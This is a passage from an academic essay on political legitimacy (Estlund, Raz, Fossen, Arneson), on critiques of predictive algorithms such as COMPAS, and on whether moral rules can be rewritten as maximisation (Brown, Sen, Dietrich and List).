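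The inference needs a further premise, that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. Writing for Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund pointed out that, on this premise, we could discover whether Catholics had a right to rule just by discovering whether they were correct. He thought this plainly wrong, and no better if we replace the Catholics with economists. His own argument has two premises:

1. Nobody may rule others unless the justification is acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Reasonable views include many mistaken ones, but not those that are crazy or vicious.
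2. Whichever group claims to know best, some reasonable people will doubt its claim.
3. Therefore, knowing best gives no group a right to rule.

Estlund's opponent in that exchange was the economist Bryan Caplan, whose research had taken into account the possibility that educated people's opinions reflect their race, class, gender or religion. Estlund replied that educated people might share another bias that nobody had thought of yet. He only had to show that a reasonable citizen could suspect such a bias, not that it existed.

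In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan answered that "because I know best" is a far better reason than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's requirement comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. The charge of circularity is a little unfair, since the requirement doesn't mention voting and also excludes rule by priests. But the requirement depends heavily on what "reasonable" means, and Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, reports that critics doubt there is any principled way to decide whose objections count. If reasonable people can distrust experts, they can presumably distrust majorities too.

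Estlund argues that the accuracy of a procedure helps to give its decisions authority. He doesn't think majorities are right because they are large, or that fairness is enough. Tossing a coin between two policies would be perfectly fair, but few people would accept it as a way of making laws. He compares democracy to trial by jury. A jailer must not release a prisoner whom a jury has convicted, even if the jury made a mistake, partly because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth. If juries reached the right verdict 90 per cent of the time and an unusually shrewd jailer would reach it 95 per cent of the time, the jailer still could not overrule them, because on Estlund's view greater accuracy alone doesn't entitle someone to take over the decision.

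The philosopher Jason Brennan, writing for Bleeding Heart Libertarians, accepts that expertise alone gives nobody power over others. His sister-in-law, a dietitian, knows better than he does what he should eat, but she has no right to force him to eat it. Brennan thinks the case for giving well-informed citizens more political power rests instead on the principle that incompetent people shouldn't have power over anyone. This is an effective reply, because an ignorant majority also has to justify its power over others. Estlund's argument therefore works better as an objection to rule by experts than as a defense of rule by voters.

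### Taking a stance towards a regime

Simmons and Estlund both state conditions that rulers must meet. Fossen (2024), in *Facing Authority*, starts instead with someone whose friends have asked her to join a protest against the government. She can go to the square, stay at home or march in support of the regime, and whatever she does, she treats the regime as legitimate or illegitimate. Fossen calls this a practical predicament. He asks what judging a regime's legitimacy involves, and deliberately leaves open what makes a regime legitimate.

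On the usual picture, a philosopher supplies the principle, a journalist or social scientist supplies the facts, and the citizen applies one to the other. Fossen thinks this puts the hardest disagreements out of the citizen's reach, since philosophers have never agreed on the principle. By judgment he means a continuing activity that people carry on with one another, and not a decision that someone makes privately at a particular moment. It includes working out:

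- what the regime is, for example a parliamentary democracy or a police state;
- who "we" are, and whether we recognise ourselves in the people the authorities take us to be;
- what is happening, for example whether last week's events were a coup or a revolution.

These descriptions also change what they describe. If enough people treat the generals as a government and obey them, the generals become more like one. Fossen (2022, *Political Legitimacy as a Problem of Judgment*) compares judging a regime to judging a film, which nobody can do properly without having seen it. He notes that Simmons, by contrast, can declare every existing state illegitimate at once. For Simmons, it doesn't matter who is judging, or where, or when.

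A believer in criteria will ask what makes one of these judgments better than another. Fossen names several qualities, including truthfulness, integrity and responsiveness to other people and to events. But a supporter of the generals might be well informed, true to himself and willing to listen, and still be wrong. To explain why, we seem to need a standard, such as the principle that soldiers may not rule by shooting their opponents. The believer can add Estlund's argument that a principle may be true even if it doesn't immediately tell anyone what to do.

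Fossen replies that it's hard to see what "legitimate" would mean apart from the predicament of people who face a regime. He also allows criteria some role in judging, which weakens the contrast, because even if a citizen needs more than a criterion, one may still be correct. He is more persuasive against anyone who expects the right criterion to end the argument. A protester who accepted Simmons's principle would know that her government, like all others, was illegitimate, but she would still have to decide whether to go to the square.

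### Authority that people do better by following

In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate for you if its directives would guide you to act better by your own reasons than your own judgment would. He adds that the matter must be one where acting well is more important than deciding for yourself, so even a matchmaker with an excellent record has no authority over whom you marry.

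Suppose a forager judges correctly whether a mushroom is safe 70 per cent of the time, a mycologist does so 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the forager always follows the mycologist's instructions, he will be right 95 per cent of the time. If he overrules her in a random half of the cases where they disagree, that falls to 82.5 per cent. He does best if her instructions replace his own assessment, which is why Raz thought an authority's directives should not simply be weighed alongside other reasons.

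On this view, whether an authority is legitimate for someone depends on whether they do better with it than without it, so its authority can vary from person to person. A drugs regulator may have authority over most of us about which medicines are safe, but not over a pharmacologist who knows more about them than the regulator does.

Richard Arneson, the critic of Nozick's side constraints, ties legitimacy more directly to results. In his instrumentalist view, nobody has a basic right to political power, and people should have it only to the extent that giving it to them produces the best results overall. This applies to voters as well as kings, because a vote is a small share of power over other people. If parents may control their children only because it is good for the children, it is hard to see why voters should face a weaker test for power over strangers. Arneson might also hold the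 pharmacologist to the same rules as everyone else, if exempting experts would encourage quacks to exempt themselves.

Instrumentalists therefore have a straightforward answer to Estlund, which is that people have the right to rule when things go best with them in charge. Being right about religion wouldn't give Catholics that right, since religious governments tend to persecute people and are hard to correct. Hearings, elections and appeals can all be justified by the mistakes and abuse they prevent.

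The difficulty with Arneson's view is that a small difference in results could transfer the right to rule. If a junta would govern 1 per cent better than an elected government, even after counting the damage done by the coup, then on his view the junta should take over. Arneson can reply that such juntas hardly ever exist. His critics think that any that did exist would still wrong the voters.

Scott Hershovitz raises a related objection to Raz's version in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, arguing that Raz's test doesn't identify when a democratic government is legitimate. A citizen might understand pensions better than parliament does. Raz can say she should still follow the pension law, because everyone needs to use the same system. But many people would say the law binds her because parliament passed it after a fair vote, whether or not obeying it helps her act well. Himma,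 in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter Than Me*, objects to inferring a right to give orders from superior knowledge. For example, a person can be foolish to ignore an excellent financial adviser without disobeying him.

Viehoff considers the service argument in its strongest form and finds that it rarely supports rule by experts. He asks why we should show respect for experts by obeying them, when we could listen to them carefully or give them trophies. The best answer is that obeying them helps us, but this is true only if we can tell who they are. Suppose a voter makes the right political decision 72 per cent of the time. Two people claim to be experts, but one is right 90 per cent of the time and the other only 50 per cent. If the voter tosses a coin to decide which of them to obey, he will be right 70 per cent of the time, which is worse than relying on himself. Obedience helps him only if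 he can pick the better of the two more than 55 per cent of the time.

Viehoff argues that in a diverse country, people either can't identify experts well enough or have reason to follow different ones, so no expert has authority over everybody. Voters can still prefer competent candidates for offices whose authority comes from something other than expertise.

This argument counts against rule by experts but supports the comparative view quite well, because it explains why we resist such rule without any special principle about procedures. If everyone could recognise the best ruler at a glance, Viehoff's objection would no longer apply, and Estlund's probably wouldn't either, since no reasonable person would doubt her claim. The remaining disagreement would be with Simmons, who would still say that she needed our consent.

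### Decisions based on predictions about people

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) provides a recent practical test of these theories. It examines programs that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future, when that prediction determines how an institution treats the person. It excludes programs that only copy human verdicts.

Wang and colleagues looked for examples in the top hundred *New York Times* search results for "algorithm", the news site Rest of World, papers from a major machine learning conference, and Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. They also used reports from industry and non-profit groups. From 387 sources they compiled 47 possible examples, and chose eight that were widespread, still in use, well documented and important in people's lives. The eight programs predict reoffending before trial, child maltreatment,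 job performance, dropping out of college, loan repayment, suicide, medical need and life insurance risk. They then checked each program for seven shortcomings.

| Shortcoming | Example |
|---|---|
| A good forecast may not lead to a good action | A student may be likely to drop out only because she is moving to another city, so help with her studies won't keep her |
| The program predicts a stand-in for what matters | COMPAS predicts arrests, because nobody can observe every crime |
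| The data come from different people or places | In some areas that use one pre-trial program, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
| People's lives are hard to predict | A formula using two facts about a defendant does about as well as COMPAS, which had 137 |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | Among defendants who don't reoffend, COMPAS is more likely to give Black defendants a high score |
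| People can't effectively challenge decisions | A Dutch system led to false accusations of welfare fraud against 30,000 parents |
| People adapt to the program | A proposed score for allocating kidneys gave patients less reason to look after the ones they had |

Better data can't always remove the unequal errors. Suppose that, in each of two groups of 100 people, 60 per cent of those with high scores reoffend and 20 per cent of those with low scores do. If 50 people in the first group have high scores, 60 people in that group won't reoffend, and 20 of those 60, a third, will have high scores. If only 20 people in the second group have high scores, the figure is 8 out of 72, a ninth. A high score implies the same chance of reoffending in both groups, but people who won't reoffend are three times as likely to get one in the first group. Somebody has to decide whether it matters more that scores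 mean the same thing or that errors are equally common. Wang and colleagues regard this as a political question and observe that developers rarely put it to the people affected.

They found at least some evidence of every shortcoming in all eight programs. For COMPAS, six of the seven findings come from research on COMPAS itself. For Velogica, which life insurers use, all seven depend on partial evidence, such as research on similar programs. News searches also tend to turn up programs that have already caused trouble. The cases therefore show that these problems are common among prominent programs. The claim that all such programs have them depends on a further argument, that the problems arise from steps every developer has to take.

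Wang and colleagues assume that a legitimate program must at least do what its developers promise, which is usually to be accurate, fair and efficient. They don't otherwise adopt a theory of legitimacy. The public has gone along with these programs because of those promises, so an institution that uses a program without fulfilling them is misleading the public and exceeding the power it was given. A court that jails people because of a bad forecast is therefore misusing its power as well as making a mistake. They conclude that developers should have to justify their programs before using them, and they offer 27 questions for developers to answer.

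Most of this is compatible with instrumentalism. A program that did everything promised of it would meet the minimum condition, and Wang and colleagues allow that a flawed program might be legitimate if every alternative caused serious harm. They depart from instrumentalism when they object that these programs transfer authority from public representatives to technicians and private companies, and leave little to deliberate about except what to predict. That objection would still apply if COMPAS were more accurate.

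Their favourite contrast comes from the distribution of the first COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. Officials used broad categories, although a predictive program could have ranked everyone by risk of death. They put health workers near the front, partly because of their risk and partly to recognise their courage. People could understand the categories, argue about them and estimate when their own turn would come.

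Defenders of prediction can point out that such categories have faults too. Wang and colleagues discuss Johnson and Zhang's argument that officials often choose crude categories, seldom test them and give in to interest groups. They also discuss Kleinberg and colleagues, who argue that many policy decisions need only a good forecast, just as deciding whether to carry an umbrella requires only knowing whether it will rain. One proposal is to stop giving hip and knee replacements to patients who will probably die soon afterwards. If Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, gave the operations meant for the riskiest tenth of patients to others, it would prevent 10,512 futile operations but also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

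Wang and colleagues object that for every futile operation this prevents, nearly four people are denied surgery because of a wrong prediction. Other patients would receive those operations and might benefit more, so the objection doesn't settle the comparison. It is stronger as an objection about who decides, since the patients would have no say in how much risk was worth taking.

Wang and colleagues called predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate" in their 2023 draft. In the abstract they published in 2024, they wrote that concerns about it "cause it to fail on its own terms". The later wording fits their evidence better, because they mostly document its failure to deliver what it promises.

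One of the four has since put more emphasis on legitimacy. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS's false alarms were nearly twice as common for Black defendants as for white defendants. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no difference. Jailing people for what they might do is arguably unjust either way, because it fails to respect them as responsible agents, though Narayanan presents this as a matter for debate, not as his own conclusion. He also traces many of the harms to a lack of explanations and appeals, which bias audits don't address.

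An earlier proposal, *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022), makes openness to criticism the test of legitimacy. It requires people who advise a decision-maker to give a justification that convinces her and to actively seek as many different counterarguments as possible. COMPAS fails this test because its hidden assumptions keep out relevant criticism. A program could fail even if it were much more accurate than one that passed.

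Other recent work focuses again on results. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), by Wang, Kapoor, Barocas, Narayanan and others, treats a prediction program as a policy whose effects researchers should study as a whole. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares the benefit of better forecasts with that of expanding an agency's capacity to help people. If hiring more caseworkers would help more unemployed people than buying a better program, that is a good reason not to buy the program, and it would be just as good a reason if everyone agreed that the agency was entitled to buy it.

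### Counting the procedure as part of the result

A defender of comparison can reply that a procedure is part of what happens, so the platform can value a hearing for its own sake, as it can any other morally relevant feature. This is sensible up to a point, because people care how institutions treat them, and the platform can then weigh a longer hearing against the delay.

Authority is harder to add to an option's score, because we have to know who has it before we can list the options correctly. Suppose Joe would choose bail conditions worth 10, Magistrate Smith would choose conditions worth 6, and we add 3 points when the proper person decides. Joe's choice scores higher, 10 to 9. But his conditions would bind nobody, so "Joe sets bail" should not have been listed as an option. He can offer advice or lock the defendant up by force.

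An instrumentalist can accept this and compare ways of appointing magistrates instead. Most people think about courts roughly this way, and it explains why Smith's mediocre conditions count and Joe's excellent ones don't. But it doesn't explain how the best system can bind someone who never agreed to it, unless good results alone can create that obligation, which Simmons denies.

Consent also works differently when it is treated as one factor in a score. If a patient's agreement only adds points to an operation, a surgeon can make up for its absence by operating extremely well. Yet patients who refuse surgery usually think their refusal settles the matter. The surgeon could give consent so much weight that she never operates without it, but she would still be the one choosing the weight. Similarly, an account holder who says that a platform's staff have no right to judge her will not be satisfied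 to hear that they gave her objection some weight in their decision.

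## Whether rules of permissibility can be rewritten as maximisation

Some philosophers believe that every plausible moral theory can be rewritten as one that tells people to bring about the highest-ranked outcome and gives the same verdict in every case. They call this "consequentializing" the theory, after consequentialism, the view that an act is right if its outcome is the best available. For example, a surgeon who thinks that only the patient can decide will treat the same patients as a surgeon who gives consent so much weight that she never operates without it. Whether every plausible theory can be rewritten this way is partly a mathematical question, and it has a fairly exact answer. It is less clear what a successful rewriting would tell us about why actions are wrong.

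### The recipe and the reasons for using it

In 1993, the philosopher James Dreier gave the standard method, which counts every feature of an action that matters under a theory as a feature of the action's outcome. If the theory forbids breaking promises, the maximising version counts a broken promise as a bad feature of an outcome. If the ban is absolute, the maximising version ranks every outcome with a broken promise below every outcome without one, however much happiness breaking the promise would bring. This works only if "outcome" means everything that would be true if the agent acted, including the fact that she acted that way, and not just what her action causes.

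To rewrite many theories as maximisation, philosophers usually give each agent a separate ranking of outcomes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains. If everyone shared one ranking that simply counted broken promises as bad, Abe would have to break one to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking two, which is the kind of verdict that Nozick's side constraints rule out. But Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should rank the outcome in which he keeps his word and the others break theirs above the one in which only he breaks his. A bystander can rank them the other way round.

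The encyclopedia distinguishes three motives for using the recipe. Earnest consequentializers, such as Douglas Portmore, hope to find a better theory. They like the idea that people may always bring about the outcome they ought to prefer, but they reject many of utilitarianism's verdicts, for example that we may kill an innocent person to produce slightly more pleasure overall. They can give up some of the original theory's verdicts if the result is more believable as a whole.

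Notational consequentializers, including Dreier, think that a theory and its twin are the same theory, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. They therefore see the contrast between maximising and obeying rules as only a difference in notation. Pragmatic consequentializers need not accept the twin. They want a ranking because decision theory requires one, as when Seth Lazar applies moral prohibitions to cases of risk.

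Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, points out that the earnest and notational arguments are incompatible. If a theory's consequentialist version is the same theory as the original, it can't be more attractive. And if "best" only means "most worthy of choice", then it is true by definition that people may always do what is best, so this is no reason to prefer consequentialism to its rivals.

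### Brown's three conditions

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, worked out which theories have a twin. In his model, an outcome is a complete way the world might go, and any finite set of one or more outcomes can be a menu. A theory appears as a function R. Given an agent i and a menu A, it picks out the outcomes that the agent may permissibly bring about, written Rᵢ(A). The model leaves out the theory's reasons for its verdicts. Brown counts a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of outcomes such that, for every agent and every menu, the permissible outcomes are the ones at the top. He proves that a theory passes this test if and only if it meets three conditions:

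- Agent neutrality: Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A). Any two agents who face the same menu may bring about the same outcomes.
- No moral dilemmas: Rᵢ(A) is never empty, so every menu contains something permissible.
- Dominance: if x is permissible and y is wrong on some menu, then y is wrong on every menu that contains x.

Dominance is the least obvious of these. A ranking that makes x permissible and y wrong must place x above y. Their order stays the same when other outcomes are added to the menu or removed from it, so y can never be at the top while x is available.

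To show that the three conditions are enough, Brown builds the ranking from choices between two outcomes. He ranks y at least as high as x if y is permissible when only x and y are available. At least one of the two is always permissible, so the ranking is complete. Suppose it weren't transitive, with y at least as high as x, and z at least as high as y, but z below x. Since z is wrong when x is the only alternative, dominance makes z wrong when all three are available. Then y must be wrong there too, because if it were permissible, dominance would make z wrong whenever y was available, but z is permissible when y is the only alternative. By the same reasoning, x is wrong as well. None of the three would then be permissible, which the condition against dilemmas rules out, so the ranking must be transitive.

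Brown's main example of a theory that fails the test is a satisficing one, which accepts outcomes that are good enough. Under this theory, an outcome is permissible if its total well-being is at least 80 per cent of that in the best available outcome.

| Well-being of the outcomes on the menu | 80% of the best | Permissible | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 80 and 120 | 96 | 100 and 120 | 80 |
| 100, 80 and 60 | 80 | 100 and 80 | 60 |

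When an outcome worth 120 is available, the outcome worth 100 is permissible and the one worth 80 is wrong. Dominance then requires 80 to be wrong wherever 100 is available. But when 60 replaces 120, 80 becomes permissible even though 100 is still available, so no ranking can give both verdicts on 80.

The same thing happens if the platform permits any option within two points of the best. With the original three options, suspension at 7 and verification at 5.2 both pass. If somebody then thinks of hiding the account's posts, which is worth 8, suspension still passes but verification fails. The rule uses only expected utilities, but it can't be rewritten as maximising them, or any other quantity whose value for each option stays the same when other options are added. So a threshold that moves with the best option can prevent a rule from being rewritten as maximisation.

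Brown defines "the good" as the one thing that everybody ought to maximise, so satisficers must deny that the good exists in this sense. They therefore disagree with ordinary utilitarians about more than how much good to demand. Brown compares the good to phlogiston, which eighteenth-century chemists defined as the substance that burning things release. "Burning releases phlogiston" sounds true by definition, but it is false because there is no such substance. "We ought to maximise the good" could also be false because nothing fits the definition of the good.

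Rules that let people put themselves last also break dominance. Brown discusses a theory by the philosopher Ted Sider, on which an act is permissible if it produces either the most well-being in total or the most for everyone except the agent. Suppose Maria has these options:

| Option | Maria's well-being | Stranger's well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Help both | 1 | 1 |
| Help only the stranger | 0 | 1 |
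| Help only herself | 1 | 0 |

She may help both, since that gives the highest total, or only the stranger, since nothing else she can do is better for the stranger. She is not permitted to help only herself. But if she can't help both, the two remaining options have the same total, and she may choose either. These verdicts seem sensible, because helping only herself is selfish if she could also have helped the stranger at no loss, but excusable if she couldn't. So not every reasonable rule of permissibility obeys dominance.

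The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless counts such theories as consequentialist because they judge acts by ranking outcomes, even though they use two rankings instead of one. A related theory also lets people favour themselves. Suppose you have two painkillers and need both to relieve your pain, while two strangers in equal pain need only one each. The first ranking considers only other people's well-being, and the second considers everyone's but multiplies yours by ten. Giving the painkillers away scores higher on the first ranking, by 2 to 0, and keeping them scores higher on the second, by 10 to 2, so you may do either. If maximisers are allowed two rankings, they can explain many more permissions than Brown's test would allow, though the number ten is arbitrary.

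### Limits that never change

A fixed limit behaves differently from a moving threshold. Suppose that some outcomes are forbidden, and that the set of forbidden outcomes, F, is the same for every agent and every menu. Suppose also that refraining is always on offer and always allowed, so that every menu contains at least one outcome outside F. An agent removes everything in F and then chooses the most valuable of the remaining outcomes, using some complete ranking V. We can turn this into a single ranking with three rules:

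1. Every allowed outcome ranks above every forbidden one.
2. Allowed outcomes keep their order in V.
3. Forbidden outcomes also keep their order in V.

The resulting ranking is complete and transitive because it places one ordered list on top of another. Every menu contains an allowed outcome, so the top-ranked outcome is always allowed. By the second rule, it is also the allowed outcome that V ranks highest, which is what the agent would have chosen by filtering and then maximising.

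For example, when the platform's figures for an abusive account are combined with a rule against suspending anyone unheard, verification ranks first, doing nothing second and suspension last. Suspension would stay last even if it were worth a million, because a ranking can put an outcome last whatever its value, whereas a high enough value would outweigh a deduction of a few points.

Some gates only sort options into allowed and forbidden, and let the agent choose freely among the allowed ones. These are even easier to rewrite as maximisation, because the ranking has only two levels, with every allowed outcome tied at the top. The permission steps that Liu and Lavi propose for automated systems therefore count as maximisation in form, provided that the required conditions don't vary with the menu and the system may always decline to act.

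Both assumptions matter. If every option on a menu were forbidden, the filter would leave nothing, but the combined ranking would still put the least bad option first. A grid operator with a duty to maintain supply could be in that position, because refraining would break the duty. Forbidden outcomes are never chosen while refraining is allowed, so the agent's choices don't show how those outcomes rank against one another. Several rankings fit the same verdicts, so the rule is a form of maximisation but doesn't meet Brown's demand for exactly one ranking.

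The assumption that F is the same for everyone excludes Nozick's side constraints. The moderator from the earlier example can stop a colleague from suspending two people unheard only by suspending a third unheard. If F contains every outcome in which anybody suspends a user unheard, both of her options are forbidden. If F contains only the outcomes in which she does so herself, her forbidden set differs from her colleague's.

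### Duties that differ between people, and dilemmas

Suppose that in one outcome Abe breaks a promise and Bert keeps his, and in another the reverse happens. If each man must avoid breaking his own promises, Abe has to choose the outcome in which Bert breaks his promise, and Bert has to choose the one in which Abe does. They face the same menu but are not permitted to make the same choice, so agent neutrality fails.

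The usual reply is that value can be relative to the agent. Two runners, Abe and Bert, share the goal of winning, but if Abe crosses the line first, only Abe achieves it. Perhaps everyone likewise ought to maximise the same thing, keeping one's own promises. Brown models this by ranking pairs, each made up of an outcome and an agent. But nobody ever has to choose between being Abe in one outcome and being Bert in another, so we can rearrange those comparisons however we like without changing any verdict about what is permissible. Many rankings therefore fit the verdicts, never exactly one. Brown concludes that if people have duties like keeping their own promises, each person has a different good to maximise, rather than one good shared by all.

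This objection is strong against the idea that morality gives everyone a common aim, but weaker against the view that each agent decides by comparing options. Decision theory does not require Abe and Bert to share a utility function, so Abe can still decide what to do by choosing the option he ranks highest.

But his ranking may look very odd. Schroeder notes that to reproduce a ban on lying even when a lie would prevent other lies, each agent must treat her lie now as many times worse than anybody else's lies or her own future ones. If the ban is absolute, she must treat it as infinitely worse. Yet someone can believe that she must not lie today, even to keep herself from lying twice tomorrow, without believing that today's lie would be infinitely worse.

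Dilemmas are harder to fit into a ranking. Suppose a guard has promised to protect two families but can protect only one. If breaking a promise is always wrong, everything he can do is wrong. But any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many outcomes has at least one highest-ranked outcome, so a maximiser always has a permissible option.

One reply, suggested by the philosopher Martin Peterson, is to allow circular rankings. If A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, then each outcome has another above it, and all three are wrong. But this gives up transitivity and needs at least three options. With only two, as in the guard's case, each outcome would have to outrank the other.

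Another reply is that the two outcomes are incomparable. Neither is then at least as good as every alternative, so an agent who must choose an outcome that good cannot do so. Brown objects that an option nothing beats is surely among the best. If a guide promises to show you a sight second to none in Britain and takes you to Salisbury Cathedral, you can't complain just because the cathedral can't be compared with Stonehenge. Consequentialists ought to say that an unbeaten option is permissible, which removes the dilemma the reply was meant to reproduce.

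Dreier responds that no plausible theory contains dilemmas. Brown also finds dilemmas implausible, and he is glad that consequentialism excludes them, because a doctrine compatible with everything would be empty. This is reasonable, but it narrows the claim from "every theory has a twin" to "every theory worth believing has one". People who think the guard will do wrong whatever he does may fairly say that the maximiser has simply rejected their view.

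### Norms that depend on what else is on offer

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who takes nothing if one apple is left in the basket, because taking the last one would be rude, but takes an apple if two are left. When there is only one apple, taking it is wrong and taking nothing is permissible, so dominance would forbid her to take that same apple when there is a second in the basket. Her choices are sensible, but no ranking of "this apple", "that apple" and "nothing" matches them.

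Sen later suggested, in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), that people like this guest act under self-imposed constraints. The guest narrows the menu to what she can politely take, then chooses what she likes best. She filters and then maximises, as with a fixed limit, but here the filter depends on the menu.

| Apples in the basket | What manners forbid | What is left | What she takes |
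|---|---|---|---|
| One | Taking the apple | Nothing | Nothing |
| Two | No option | Either apple, or nothing | An apple |

She prefers an apple to nothing in both cases. The economists Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura made this idea precise in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (2009) by representing a norm as a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that may not be chosen from it. A person's choices are "norm-conditionally rationalizable" if, under a single preference relation, she always chooses the best of the options that the norm allows. Economists normally infer that somebody who chooses x when y is available likes x at least as much as y. Bossert and Suzumura allow the inference only if the norm permitted her to choose y, so we can't infer from the guest's refusal of the last apple whether she likes apples.

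Their result partly supports each side. The guest is a consistent maximiser once we know the rules she follows, so obeying norms doesn't make her irrational. But she maximises only over the options the norm permits, and no ranking of the original options could replace the norm. An observer also has to know the norm independently of her choices. Otherwise he could suppose that it forbids everything she didn't choose and that she is indifferent among the rest, and any behaviour would then count as maximising.

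A defender of maximisation can instead describe the options more fully. "Taking the last apple" is a different outcome from "taking an apple and leaving one", and the guest ranks taking an apple and leaving one first, taking nothing second and taking the last apple third. This redescription is natural, since the other guests are worse off if the basket is empty, but the method has no obvious stopping point. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, show that if we write the whole menu into the description of each option, every option appears on only one menu, and a ranking can then reproduce any set of verdicts. Even a rule that permitted suspensions only on menus with an odd number of options would count as maximisation, though the ranking would only restate the rule's verdicts in another form.

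Dietrich and List prefer to represent a theory by specifying which properties matter in each situation and how they matter. A weighing relation specifies which sets of properties outweigh which others, and an option is permissible if its relevant properties at least match those of every alternative. A property may belong to an option wherever it appears, as when a meal is vegetarian, or it may depend on the alternatives, as when a meal is the most calorific on offer. The satisficing theory needs only one property of the second kind, having at least 80 per cent of the welfare of every alternative.

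They use this to separate two things that Brown's test combines. They call a theory consequentialist if only properties that belong to the option itself matter, and teleological if the weighing relation could be a ranking from better to worse. An example that comes from the philosopher Larry Temkin shows how a theory can be teleological without being consequentialist:

| Option | Total welfare |
|---|---|
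| Cure one young person of a terminal illness | 5,000 |
| Save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment | 10,000 |
| Save several billion people from a very slight impairment | 15,000 |

Suppose we ought to treat the considerable impairment rather than the terminal illness, and the slight impairment rather than the considerable one, because total welfare is greater each time. But we ought to cure the terminal illness rather than treat the slight impairment, because letting someone die to spare others something so minor would be disrespectful. These verdicts form a cycle, so no ranking of the three options fits them. Dietrich and List add a property, disrespect, which treating the slight impairment has only when curing the terminal illness is also an option. They rank every set of properties without disrespect above every set with it, and rank sets that are alike in this respect by welfare.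 This ranking has no cycle and gives all three verdicts. When all three options are available, it recommends treating the considerable impairment.

This ranking compares reasons in a situation, not outcomes by themselves. Like redescription, the method can represent any pattern of choice if we allow any property to matter, including "being this option on this menu". Dietrich and List accept that we must first decide which properties could be reasons. That is a moral decision, and the formal representation doesn't settle it.

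### Whether the same verdicts make the same theory

People can disagree about what a successful rewriting shows. Dreier suspects that verdicts are all that matters in a moral theory. He imagines one person who thinks equality helps make an act right without making its outcome good, and another who thinks equality makes the outcome good and thereby helps make the act right. Equality has the same role in both theories, and Dreier believes the two would soon realise they disagreed only about a word. He doubts that we have any idea of a good outcome independent of our idea of what to choose.

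Schroeder replies with a theory that Nozick described, on which we should maximise the happiness of all living beings but must never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one creature's gain can make up for another's loss. The ban only divides actions into permitted and forbidden. A person who holds this theory has a good reason, beyond a preference about wording, to say that happiness is what makes outcomes good and that the ban is something else, because the two differ in structure and grounds.

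Merging constraints and the goodness of results into one ranking also hides some information. Suppose a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. Many opponents of consequentialism would say this is wrong even though it has a better result than respecting the parents' refusal. Schroeder calls such acts "better-but-wrong". The logician Paul McNamara has developed a system that would place every act that respects the constraints above every act that breaks them. The doctor's act then ranks, at best, just below the least good permissible act, where giving slightly too little to charity would also rank. Schroeder thinks the system has been very fruitful but makes this distinctive kind of wrongdoing easy to overlook.

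The same method also works in reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how to "Kantianize" utilitarianism by starting with the Kantian view that an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity, then adding that an act shows proper respect exactly when it maximises pleasure. The resulting theory gives the same verdicts as utilitarianism. If matching verdicts proved that Kantians were really maximisers, they would also prove that utilitarians were really Kantians. Dreier accepts that theories can be rewritten in both directions, but prefers the maximising form because he finds it more useful.

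Theories that give the same verdicts can also commit people to different conclusions if they change their minds about something else. One person might think we should maximise pleasure because God, who is perfectly good, wants us to, while another thinks we should because pleasure makes outcomes better. If both became convinced that God wanted us to torture children for fun, only the first would have to conclude that doing so was right. Dietrich and List compare such cases to rival scientific theories that fit all the same observations. Which theory is true matters to somebody who wants to know why things happen, though it may not matter to somebody who wants only accurate predictions.

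Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, denies that a rule and its maximising version even give the same verdicts. A gangster in one of Derek Parfit's examples pays for his coffee but would steal it if that suited him better. An honest customer pays because she owes the money. Both do the right thing, but Hurley argues that for Aristotle and Kant only the honest customer acts rightly, or as duty requires. He takes this to be a verdict on her action and not just on her character. He compares her action to knowledge and the gangster's to a true belief held for bad reasons.

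The twin does not reproduce this verdict if it ranks outcomes only by what people do. If it also ranks them by people's reasons, the best outcome is one where the agent does the right thing for the right reasons, and Hurley thinks this merely repeats Aristotle's or Kant's theory. His argument is a problem for anyone who hopes to turn Kant's theory into a consequentialist one, but it is weaker against a narrower claim about permissibility. The gangster is permitted to pay for his coffee whatever his reasons, and a ranking of outcomes can easily reproduce that. Notational consequentializers might welcome the charge of repetition, since they believe that a theory and its twin are the same.

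For earnest consequentializers, repetition would be a serious fault. One way to produce a twin is to first check which acts the original theory permits, then rank their outcomes above those of the acts it forbids. That ranking is circular, like a penalty that the platform's staff set to match a verdict they had already reached. The philosophers E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross made a related objection in the early twentieth century. They thought that if broken promises are bad, it is only because breaking a promise is wrong.

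Earnest consequentializers try to avoid circularity by finding independent evidence for the ranking. They ask what people ought to prefer, which is often separate from what they ought to do. If your child is in the smaller of two groups of drowning people, you may reasonably hope that a rescuer saves her group, while accepting that he ought to save the larger one. But independent preferences can conflict with the verdicts they are supposed to explain. A mother might think that she ought to turn her daughter in to the police and also that she ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't. An earnest consequentializer has to give up one of these judgments. This makes the theory informative, because it can be wrong, but it may no longer give the same verdicts as the theory it started from.

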